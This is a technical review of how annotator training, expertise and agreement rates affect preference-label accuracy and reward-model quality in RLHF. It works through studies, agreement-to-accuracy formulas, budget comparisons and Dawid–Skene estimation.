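Gated instruction both trains and screens workers. They read each rule next to a practice question, get immediate feedback on their answer, and take a quiz at the end. Those who fail may repeat the lesson a limited number of times before the project dismisses them. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) adopted this method after cheaper ones failed in pilots.

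The main task was to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. This is difficult because the official guidelines count a national official as living in her country but not a city official as living in her city. In the pilots, workers saw a description, the instructions and one sample question, and many answered inconsistently or did not understand the rules. The researchers tried to select good workers using questions with known answers, but this did not work. They thought this was because it did not teach workers the rules. They also tried keeping only workers who wrote more complex justifications, but this had little effect and shrank the pool.

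These observations suggest that instruction works better than screening for tasks with complicated rules, but they are impressions from pilots. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy figures for workers with and without the lessons. Every worker in the main experiments had passed the gated course, so the experiments could not measure its effect.

The main experiments compared two ways of getting trained workers to reconsider an answer. Thirty-eight workers discussed their disagreements with a partner by text chat, and 12 read a single written argument for the opposite answer. Across 23 difficult questions, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after discussion and by 6.8 after reading. Discussion took about 225 seconds of a worker's time per disagreement, compared with 14 for reading.

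These gains were on the same questions that the workers had just discussed. A project that trains annotators needs them to do better on new questions, and Chen and colleagues tested this with four. Workers who had argued with nobody got 66.7% right, those who had read a counter-argument 69.3%, and those who had held discussions 73.9%. The results were in the expected order, but the differences were not statistically significant, and four questions are too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. Chen and colleagues also coded the discussions in which someone changed their answer. The reason was learning about the rules in only 18% of cases, and the partner's argument about that particular sentence in 79%.

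Discussing a disagreement can thus correct a label without improving the labeller much. Chen and colleagues also doubted that discussion is worth the cost for ordinary training data. They thought it might be more cost-effective to skip most quality control and buy a larger number of noisy labels.

### A calibration workshop for seven clinical trainees

The clearest comparison of the same people before and after a training session comes from research on mental-health chatbots. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots do people's coping and decision-making for them. Three clinical experts wrote a manual with 20 attributes to rate, such as how directive a response is. Seven reviewers from graduate programmes in clinical psychology then used it to rate users' messages and five chatbots' responses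 to each message.

Each reviewer gave about 400 ratings independently. The whole group then attended a workshop on the ratings that had caused disagreement, and each gave another 400. The three experts agreed on a reference answer for every rating. The table gives the share of each reviewer's ratings that matched the reference answers.

| Reviewer | Before the workshop | After the workshop | Change in points |
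|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| 3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| 6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| 7 | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| All seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |

Badawi and colleagues published an average gain of 4.6 points, which leaves out reviewer 7, whom they dropped after the second round. Since they used that round to decide whom to keep, the gain for all seven reviewers is the fairer estimate. Agreement with the experts rose from 73.6% for the original seven to 78.8% for the six who stayed. Of that 5.2-point rise, 3.8 points came from the same people matching the experts more often and 1.4 from dropping the weakest reviewer, a breakdown that most projects never publish.

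If the seven reviewers are a fair sample of such trainees, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 0.6 to 7.0 points. The interval does not account for a more serious uncertainty, which is that the reviewers rated different messages and responses in the two rounds. This prevented them from simply remembering the right answers, but a slightly easier second set could have produced the whole gain. At OpenAI, the researchers' agreement varied by 15 points with the difficulty of the summaries alone. Badawi and colleagues had no group that rated both sets without attending the workshop, which would have shown whether the second set was easier.

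The reviewers also started with clinical backgrounds, a coding manual with worked examples and some training in using it, so the study measures what one more session adds for specialists who already know the task. Even if the workshop caused all of the gain, it removed only about a seventh of the disagreement with the experts. BeaverTails reported a gain of about 25 points, but its workers had more room to improve because they started with criteria that the researchers later called too simple.

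### Lay and clinical ratings of emotional support

Expertise is harder to study than instruction because researchers can't assign people a professional background and can only compare people who already differ. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, made this kind of comparison using a chatbot's replies to people who had posted on Reddit to vent or ask for advice. They looked for nine behaviours, grouped into soothing the user, reframing the situation so that the user sees it differently, and endorsing the user's account, for example by agreeing that a friend behaved badly.

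Chi and colleagues had two raters from a university's professional counselling programme code 60 replies, marking whether each behaviour was present and how strong it was. Ninety-four adults recruited through Prolific did the same, using instructions adapted for lay people. Each lay participant read one post and three replies, so about three people rated each reply. Two language models, Qwen and Claude, also rated the replies.

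| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clinical raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating and average clinical rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and average clinical rating | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and average clinical rating | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The figures are quadratic-weighted kappas, except in the second row, which gives an intraclass correlation, a closely related measure. Clinical raters were far more consistent than lay raters on all three behaviours, but even they found endorsement hard to judge. Their figure for it was 0.40, with a wide interval of 0.04 to 0.64 because there were only 60 replies.

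The reasoning behind normalised cross-kappa helps show whether the lay raters had a different idea of endorsement or applied the same idea inconsistently. If one lay rater's reliability is 0.08, a standard formula for averages gives the average of three a reliability of about 0.21. The average of the two clinical raters has a reliability of about 0.57. Two groups with exactly the same standard would then be expected to agree at only $\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.57}$, or about 0.34. The observed agreement was 0.41, so inconsistency is enough to explain the poor match on endorsement, and nothing indicates that the lay raters had a different standard. For soothing and reframing, the observed figures of 0.53 and 0.51 are below the expected figures of about 0.68 and 0.65, which suggests some difference in standards or in how the two groups read their instructions. These calculations are only rough because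 there were so few replies.

Chi and colleagues instead emphasise that when both clinical raters had marked a form of endorsement as present, a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). When the clinical raters agreed that it was absent, the lay majority agreed in 86% of cases. The pattern was reversed for soothing, where the lay majority agreed with the clinical raters on 86% of instances but only 59% of absences. Majority voting may explain part of this, because soothing appeared in most of the chatbot's replies and endorsement in a minority, and a majority of unsure raters will tend to give the more common answer.

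Besides having less expertise, the lay raters had simpler instructions and almost no practice, since each rated three replies while each clinical rater coded 60. An hour of practice with feedback might have closed some of the gap between the groups, but the study cannot show how much.

The lay participants also rated how helpful each reply was, which is closer to a preference label. Chi and colleagues had asked the chatbot to write as a close friend, as a therapist, or with no role. It endorsed more and reframed less as a friend than as a therapist. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay people gave the friend's replies 2.87 on average and the therapist's 2.78, a difference well within the margin the researchers had set in advance as negligible. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn little about endorsement. But the two roles differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation,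 so even attentive raters might have found the replies about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues compared clinical and lay raters only on behaviours, not on helpfulness, so the result does not show that clinicians would have preferred different replies.

Crowd workers' difficulties go beyond emotional support. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* covers 14 text-annotation papers, and in 11 of them language models matched the human coders better than crowd workers did. The 95% interval for the average gap in alpha is 0.033 to 0.226. Crowd workers and coders still found mostly the same texts ambiguous, which again fits people who share a standard but apply it inconsistently. On summaries, emotional support and most of these papers, a good language model reproduced expert judgements better than untrained crowd workers did. A project that wants expert-like labels therefore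 has to train or select its workers, or explain why it doesn't use a model.

### Annotators' education in MultiPref

Of the public datasets, MultiPref comes closest to comparing ordinary and better-educated annotators on real preference labels. It contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses to mostly real user requests. Four annotators judged each pair, marking one response as slightly or clearly better, or the two as tied. The project recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific and used whether they had a bachelor's or graduate degree to qualify them and classify their expertise. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes the four annotations on each pair as coming from workers of different expertise.

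People with different levels of education labelled the same pairs, so differences between their labels could not be explained by different comparisons. However, the published figures pool all annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268. It puts the number of annotators at 189, with about 225 judgements each, while *RE-PO* (2025) reports 227 annotators in the official training data. Kaufmann and colleagues also trained their reward models on the pooled labels. These results do not show whether annotators with graduate degrees agreed more with one another, or whether their labels would produce a better reward model.

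Zhang, Wang and colleagues also calculated agreement for HelpSteer2 on the same basis, turning each annotator's two helpfulness ratings into a preference and keeping the comparisons that NVIDIA had removed for high disagreement. The kappa was 0.389. Annotators were substantively split on 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of the MultiPref pairs. NVIDIA's vendor had reviewed its annotators' work and clarified its guidelines, which may have contributed to the higher agreement, but the two datasets also had different prompts and responses, and the HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response separately instead of comparing the two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in both datasets to unclear requests and individual taste, which training would not necessarily remove.

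*LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, by Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), also used two kinds of annotator on one dataset. Five of the researchers and ten hired experts rated Korean-language answers from 31 language models on a five-point scale, with two people rating each answer. They all had a reference answer and a scoring guide for every question, and had to justify their scores. The two ratings were identical or one point apart in 83.85% of cases, compared with the 52% expected if both people chose points at random. This agreement figure again covers all pairs of annotators, so it can't show whether the hired experts matched the researchers as well as the researchers matched one another. Researchers spent an average of 146 seconds on each answer and hired experts 150, which at most suggests that the hired experts did not rush.

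### The missing randomised experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to training or no training, had both groups compare the same chatbot responses, and then trained a reward model on each group's labels. Any claim that training annotators improves a reward model therefore relies on assumptions to combine results from different settings.

The first assumption is that training itself raises agreement, rather than selection or easier material. The best before-and-after figure, the clinical trainees' 3.8 points, comes without a control group. The second is that a gain on one kind of task carries over to preferences between responses. A clinical reviewer has a manual that defines each score, but a preference annotator often has to weigh a clearer answer against a more complete one without a rule. OpenAI's 2020 instructions deliberately left annotators to learn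 this through practice. Training might help less on such questions because there is less to teach, or more because untrained annotators disagree more to begin with.

The last assumption is that higher agreement makes a better reward model. Careless errors partly cancel out over thousands of labels, so removing some of them may barely change the reward model, but errors that most annotators share do not cancel out. The value of training annotators therefore depends on which kind of error it removes, which cannot be inferred from a rise in agreement alone.

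A randomised experiment would avoid these assumptions, but its designers would have to decide, among other things, whether the two groups should supply equal numbers of labels or have equal budgets, which a study of agreement can leave open. Badawi and colleagues spent $1,500 on introducing their reviewers to the task and on the workshops. At 40 cents a comparison, that sum would buy 3,750 more labels from untrained workers. Training could therefore give better results with equal numbers of labels but worse results with equal budgets, and a project deciding how to spend its money needs the equal-budget comparison.

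The experiment would also need a neutral way to score the two reward models, because testing both on the researchers' own labels would favour the trained group's model. Each model should predict labels from both groups and from a third group that received no training and did no labelling for the project, such as the people who will use the chatbot. If the two models pick different winners in a fifth of the test comparisons and one is right two percentage points more often overall, the test set would need about 3,900 comparisons to detect that difference four times out of five. Training several models for each group, on labels from different subsets of its annotators, would show how much the result depends on which people were in the group.

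A cheaper version of this experiment could use the existing labels in MultiPref. Because the released data link each label to its annotator, researchers could train one reward model on labels from people with graduate degrees and another on labels from everyone else, using the same pairs for both. *RE-PO* already estimates the reliability of each of the dataset's annotators while training a policy, so comparing those estimates by education would not require new labels either. Such a study would compare annotators by education, not training. Because degrees are not randomly assigned, annotators who hold one may also differ in age, patience or how long they have worked on Prolific.

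## What an agreement rate implies about label errors

How much a reward model benefits from higher annotator agreement depends on how many labels were wrong before and after the increase. An agreement rate does not measure label errors directly, because two annotators can agree on a wrong label. With a few assumptions, however, we can convert the agreement rate into label accuracy, and then express a gain in accuracy as an equivalent number of extra labels.

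### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that every annotator picks it with the same probability $p$, and that one annotator's mistakes are independent of another's. Two annotators agree when both are right, which has probability $p^2$, or when both are wrong, which has probability $(1-p)^2$:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

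At 63% agreement, $2A-1$ is 0.26, its square root is 0.51, and $p$ is about 75.5%. Agreement of 73% gives a $p$ of 83.9%, and 77% gives 86.7%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a mistake by either person is enough to cause a disagreement. The quantity $2A-1$ is also Cohen's kappa for two balanced options, so in this model kappa equals $(2p-1)^2$.

If the two annotators differ in accuracy, with $p$ for one and $q$ for the other, their agreement rate $A$ satisfies $2A - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement rate between workers and researchers, so the accuracy it implies for the workers depends on how accurate the researchers were. If both groups were equally accurate, the workers were right 75.5% of the time. This falls to 69% if the researchers were right 84% of the time, and to 63% if the researchers were always right.

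Label errors also limit a reward model's test score, which is usually the share of comparisons in which the model rates the annotator's chosen response higher. A perfect reward model would match single labels only as often as the labels are right, so it would score 83.9% on labels with 73% agreement and 75.5% on labels with 63% agreement. If each label is right with probability $p$, a reward model that picks the right response with probability $a$ gets a test score of $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$. A test score of 70% therefore corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79% on the cleaner labels and 89% on the noisier ones. Two projects cannot compare their test scores without knowing how reliable their test labels are.

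### How errors reduce the value of each label

Under Bradley–Terry, an annotator prefers a response whose score is higher by $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. If a random error then reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the probability that the recorded label favours that response is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta)) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\right)$$

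Label errors pull every preference probability towards one half. If the error rate is 16.1%, as 73% agreement implies, a response whose true score is 1 higher than another's is preferred in 66% of labels, instead of the 73% expected without errors. A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of 0.65 between the two scores. It learns a gap of 1.43 where the true gap is 3, and can't learn one above 1.65 however large the true gap is. The responses keep their order, but their scores move closer together. The penalty for drifting from the starting model then weighs more heavily during policy training, which a developer can offset by lowering $\lambda$.

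The loss of information is harder to repair. For two responses of similar quality, errors shrink the preference that the labels should reveal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, while the random variation in each label stays the same. The random error of an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so recovering the same precision takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many. Since $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $2p-1$, this is

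$$\frac{n_{\text{noisy}}}{n_{\text{clean}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2A-1}$$

| Agreement between two annotators | Accuracy of each | Label error rate | Labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75.5% | 24.5% | 3.8 |
| 73% | 83.9% | 16.1% | 2.2 |
| 77% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 1.3 |

These figures are minimums that hold for close pairs. Matching one clean label takes more noisy labels when one response is clearly better, because clean labels for such a pair would almost all be the same. At a true gap of 3 and 73% agreement, it takes about 7.5 noisy labels.

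Mathematical work on preference training has found the same dependence. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied direct preference optimisation when random flips reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. They proved that the gap between the trained policy and the best one is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. To keep this bound constant as $\varepsilon$ rises, $n$ must grow as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) uses a different proof and finds the same dependence, apart from a logarithmic factor. Both results show how many labels are enough under simplified conditions, so they can't be used to calculate how many a real project needs.

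Chowdhury and colleagues obtained their result with a corrected loss:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would have given. It stops the scores from being squeezed but does not restore the lost information. It also needs an estimate of $\varepsilon$, which the researchers tuned by testing several values. An agreement rate could provide a first guess.

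Needing 3.8 times as many labels may be only a modest disadvantage, because the benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly as their number grows. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best result from optimising against a small model grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 10,000 to 38,000 comparisons brings about a fifth of the improvement between 600 and 300,000.

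### More labels, repeated labels or training

A project whose agreement rate is too low can buy more labels, collect several labels for each pair and take a vote, or train its annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of one human preference label at $0.10 to $0.70, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a project that paid $0.67. To compare the three options, suppose a project has $20,000, pays $0.50 a label, and hires workers who agree with one another 63% of the time. Suppose also that training them would cost $4,000 and raise their agreement to 73%.

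| Plan | Pairs labelled | Accuracy of the training labels | Equivalent number of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 40,000 | 75.5% | 10,400 |
| Three labels per pair, majority vote | 13,333 | 84.9% | 6,500 |
| Training, then one label per pair | 32,000 | 83.9% | 14,700 |

Voting and training produce labels of about the same accuracy, but each voted label costs three times as much. Training is the better choice here because its effect in the example is large. With an effect that large, the project could spend up to 43% of its budget on training before buying more labels would be a better use of the money. Instead of training annotators, it could hire people who already agree 73% of the time and pay them up to about 88 cents a label.

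If training raised accuracy by only 3.8 points, the gain that the seven clinical trainees showed after their workshop, it would be worth at most 24% of the budget. Their $1,500 introduction and workshops would then pay for themselves only in a project that spent more than about $6,200 on labelling. Training is mostly a fixed cost for each worker, so it suits large projects with few workers, like OpenAI's in 2020, better than projects in which each person makes twenty comparisons.

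Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) show mathematically in *How many labelers do you have?* that if $m$ people label each item and training uses all their labels separately, the variance of the classifier's error falls as $1/m$. If the labels are first reduced to a majority vote, it falls only as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Voting among three annotators therefore needs about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7, times as many labels for the same precision, close to the ratio of 1.6 between the first two rows of the table. Keeping every label has this advantage only if the model of how annotators choose is correct. If that model is wrong, extra labels per item stop helping the method that uses them all, while the majority vote keeps improving at its slower rate.

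Collecting one label per item is better than collecting several when workers are accurate enough. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) derived a threshold of 82.5% accuracy for their method on two-way choices, which corresponds to 71% agreement. In experiments on image classification, mostly with simulated workers, one label was best even for much less accurate workers. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added errors to a dataset of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the errors increased. The simple model shows the same trend, since a vote among three loses more than half of the information when annotators are 90% accurate, but only a quarter when they are barely better than chance.

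Repeated labels also make more sense when the pairs take a long time to produce. Anthropic's workers had to hold a conversation to produce each pair, so getting a second label for an existing pair took less time than producing a new pair. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set too, because each label needs to be right, and the number of clean labels doesn't measure that.

### OpenAI's three-label votes

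Data from OpenAI's 2020 project provide a rare check on these formulas. Where enough labellers had judged the same comparison, Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three labels. This majority label matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single label.

The simple model predicts these figures from other agreement rates. Agreement of 72% among labellers implies an accuracy of 83.2%, and 73% among researchers implies 83.9%. A single labeller should then match a researcher 72.5% of the time. The majority of three labellers should be right 92.5% of the time and match a researcher 79% of the time. Using the majority instead of a single labeller should therefore raise agreement with a researcher by about six points, and the observed rise was five.

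These rates come from different subsets of the data: the training comparisons in general, summaries from one model, and the comparisons that enough labellers had in common. The researchers' 73% has a standard error of four points, which alone moves the prediction for the vote between 76% and 81%.

The test can also be done without the researchers' figure. In the simple model, a three-label vote multiplies chance-corrected agreement with any outside judge by $2 - A$, where $A$ is the agreement among the labellers. Single labels had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.44 with the researchers. The multiplier here is 1.28, so the vote should have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.56, or 78% raw agreement.

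The remaining point could be rounding, but differences in difficulty between comparisons would also produce it. If half the comparisons had an agreement rate of 61% and the other half 83%, the average would still be 72% and the predicted figure for the vote would be 77%. Voting helps little on very hard comparisons, where labels are close to coin tosses, or on easy ones, where there are few errors to correct. OpenAI's result rules out the extreme case in which everyone agrees on some comparisons and guesses on the rest, because voting would then not have helped at all.

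Despite the gain, the project usually collected one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible. The formulas support this choice, because at 72% agreement a single label is worth 0.44 of a clean one, and a three-label vote is worth 0.72 but costs three times as much.

### The commitment model

So far we have assumed that every annotator has a fixed chance of being wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different model for preference labels, which have no single right answer. An annotator judges the pair carefully with probability $\eta$, called the level of commitment, and otherwise picks either response with equal probability. A careful annotator's choice is like that of a person drawn at random from the population, so if 70% of people prefer response A, a careful annotator picks A 70% of the time.

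When an expert labels the same comparisons, the rate of agreement is

$$A_{\text{expert}} = \frac{1 + \bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar c$ measures how clear the preferences are and how far the annotator and the expert share them. An agreement rate fixes only the product of $\bar c$ and $\eta$. For agreement of 63%, the product is 0.26. If careful people would agree on these pairs 73% of the time, $\bar c$ is 0.46 and the annotator judged about 57% of the pairs carefully. If the pairs are so close that careful people would agree only 63% of the time, the annotator judged all of them carefully.

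Self-agreement separates the two explanations. Liu and colleagues give the probability that an annotator repeats a choice as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\eta$ is the annotator's commitment and $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. An annotator who repeats 90% of their choices therefore has a commitment of at least 0.8. If the same person agrees with the expert only 63% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from close pairs or a different standard. Dismissing them for carelessness would be a mistake, though feedback might help if they are using a different standard.

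For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, including HelpSteer, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of an annotator's labels to judge from those checks alone whether the annotator is sufficiently committed. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows the true share of people who prefer each response. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to inspect several hundred of them every week.

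In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) applied the same idea to chatbot users who pick between two replies. Nobody can ask users to repeat their choices, so they proposed taking the replies from two models, one better than the other. Attentive users should then pick the better model more often than casual users do. But a user who picks it 60% of the time may be fully attentive if 60% of people prefer that model, or attentive only a fifth of the time if everyone does. To find out how often the better model wins, Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs.

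*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also describes an alternative model where careless annotators still follow Bradley–Terry but with a smaller coefficient on the score difference, like Kaufmann and colleagues' $\beta$. If 60% of careful people would choose one response, a half-committed annotator and an annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would both choose it about 55% of the time. If 95% would choose it, the half-committed annotator would choose it 72.5% of the time and the annotator with a $\beta$ of 0.5 would choose it 81% of the time. Because the two models differ on clear pairs, test questions with obvious answers can reveal guessing.

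### Dawid–Skene estimates of individual accuracy

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that this assumes equal reliability and independent errors. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't assume equal reliability or require knowing the right answers.

Each annotator's accuracy can be calculated from the agreement rates between pairs. Suppose three annotators label the same comparisons. Annotator 1 agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and annotators 2 and 3 agree with each other 52% of the time. If $A$ is a pair's agreement rate and $p$ is an annotator's accuracy, then $2A-1$ is the product of the pair's two values of $2p-1$. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The only positive solution is $2p-1 = 0.8$ for annotator 1 and 0.2 for the others, so their accuracies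 are 90%, 60% and 60%.

These accuracies can overturn a vote. If annotator 1 picks response A and the others pick B, the odds in favour of A are

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^2} = \frac{9}{2.25} = 4$$

so A is right with a probability of 80%, although it lost the vote two to one.

Dawid and Skene's method does this for any number of annotators and options. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label when each answer is right. The method first treats majority votes as the correct answers and estimates every annotator's matrix from them. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. This procedure is called expectation–maximisation (EM). *RE-PO* estimates annotators' reliability in a similar way for preference labels.

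*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports that in simulations with three, five or seven votes per item, the method recovered the true labels six to seven points more often than majority voting. The advantage was about three points when no simulated annotator was adversarial. But the simulated annotators made the kind of errors that the method assumes. Khetan and colleagues tried the method on real crowd labels of objects in photographs. The F1 score, a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms, was 0.433 for a classifier trained on majority votes, 0.447 with the EM estimates and 0.512 with the correct labels, so the method closed less than a fifth of the gap between majority votes and correct labels.

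The procedure also needs overlap between annotators. With one label per item, every label is its own majority vote, so every annotator is scored as perfect. OpenAI's 2020 project could have made such estimates only from its shared pool. Khetan and colleagues got around this by training a model on all the single labels and treating its predictions as the provisional answers. A worker who guesses will disagree with the model more often than a careful one, provided each has labelled enough items. With preferences, unlike photographs, the method risks mistaking a careful annotator for a careless one, because someone with unusual but defensible preferences would also disagree with the model.

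### Where the assumptions fail

Shared mistakes break the assumption of independence, and they do the most damage because agreement hides them. Suppose all annotators follow the same rule of thumb, such as preferring the more detailed answer, and apply it correctly 85% of the time. If the rule picks the wrong response in a fifth of the pairs, annotators agree 74.5% of the time and the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. Their true accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15$, or 71%. Extra labels would only repeat the mistake, as with the copied summaries that OpenAI's 2019 labellers preferred. Dawid–Skene estimation would give the lowest weight to the annotator who ignored the rule and was right.

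The formula overestimates average accuracy when pairs differ in difficulty. If annotators are right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and half the pairs are easy, their average accuracy is 77.5%. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, or 71% overall, which the formula converts into an accuracy of 83%. The result is therefore an upper limit on average accuracy, even when errors are independent and all annotators are equally able. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also drops the assumption of a constant error rate, and lets the probability of a reversed label depend on the content of the pair. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene that gives each annotator an ability $\alpha$ and each item an easiness $\beta$, and sets the probability of a correct label at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$.

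*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows how closely annotator ability and the difficulty of comparisons are linked. It assumes that errors become more common as the gap in quality between two responses shrinks, and that response quality follows a bell curve. In its example, 67.5% of labels are correct at first. Doubling the variance of response quality raises this to 72.5%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 84%. Better annotators would have exactly the same effect on accuracy as this wider spread in response quality.

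Many pairs have no right answer. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that each response has a true score and that every annotator adds a personal bias to it. Each annotator then chooses consistently, but annotators with different biases can choose differently without making an error. To measure how often such labels disagree with the true scores, Aouad and colleagues used their large reward model to score 300,000 pairs of responses from a single small model, then drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. In 33.6% of the pairs the label favoured the lower-scoring response, although no annotator was careless. If the gaps in score follow a bell curve, two careful annotators with these probabilities would agree on only about 58% of the pairs. Applying the formula to that agreement rate would give a label error rate of 30%.

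The estimate of 3.8 labels for each clean one at 63% agreement is too high if part of the disagreement is of this kind, because clean labels would contain it too. The ratio between two groups is more dependable. Suppose trained annotators judge every pair carefully and agree 73% of the time, while untrained annotators with the same preferences sometimes guess and agree 63% of the time on the same pairs. Under the commitment model, the untrained group needs $0.46/0.26$, or about 1.8, times as many labels to match the trained one. That is also the ratio of 3.8 to 2.2, so the invented project's choice between training and more labels would stay the same.

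## Experiments on label quality and reward models

If careless errors only make each label less informative, a reward model trained on cleaner labels should do better than one trained on the same number of noisier labels, though the gain should be small once labels are plentiful. The most direct test is to take comparisons labelled by several people, split them into groups by how well the labellers agreed, and train a separate reward model on each group.

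### Labels sorted by agreement

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023), working at Google, tested how annotator agreement in the training data affects reward models. They used the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released. For a post about a road trip, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries, while for a post about dating a married man all 22 preferred the same one. From the comparisons with more than one label, they built four training sets of 2,000: the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a balanced mix of agreement levels, and a random draw. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other comparisons.

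The model trained on the balanced mix predicted the test labels best, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor then had the models score news article summaries that experts had rated on four qualities. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and the experts' ratings.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
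|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Balanced mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random draw | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The random draw has the best average, but this is weak evidence that it was the best training set. The researchers note that the random draw and the balanced mix contained similar comparisons, yet their correlations for factual consistency are 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar sets can differ that much, only the gap between the low-agreement set and the other three is large enough to trust. That gap doesn't show that careless annotators were the cause, because when 22 people split evenly on a pair, the label is close to random however carefully they worked.

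Gooding and Mansoor also used each reward model to train a small summarisation model. The balanced mix produced summaries with the most word overlap with human-written ones, while the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three overlap measures. They concluded that a reward model trained only on clear cases risks learning superficial features. Word overlap is a crude measure of summary quality, so this part of the study is weaker evidence.

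Testing on human labels is also difficult because the test labels contain errors too. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) avoided this problem by using a simulated two-legged figure that had to stand, walk or run. The simulator has an exact reward for each task, so the researchers could measure how well a policy did without human judgements. Fifty people judged each pair of short clips, and the majority decided the label. In the first round, the researchers collected labels for 200 pairs, discarded 27 that most people could not judge, and trained reward models on 100 of the rest. In the table, a score of 1 means that the resulting policy did as well as one trained on the exact reward.

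| Task | 100 pairs with highest agreement | 100 random pairs | 100 pairs with lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Walking | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Running | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.87 |

Random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the normal variation between runs. All the sets were the same size, so the high-agreement set must have done worse because of the kind of pairs it contained. Because there were only 173 usable pairs, the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, which probably makes the gap between them look smaller.

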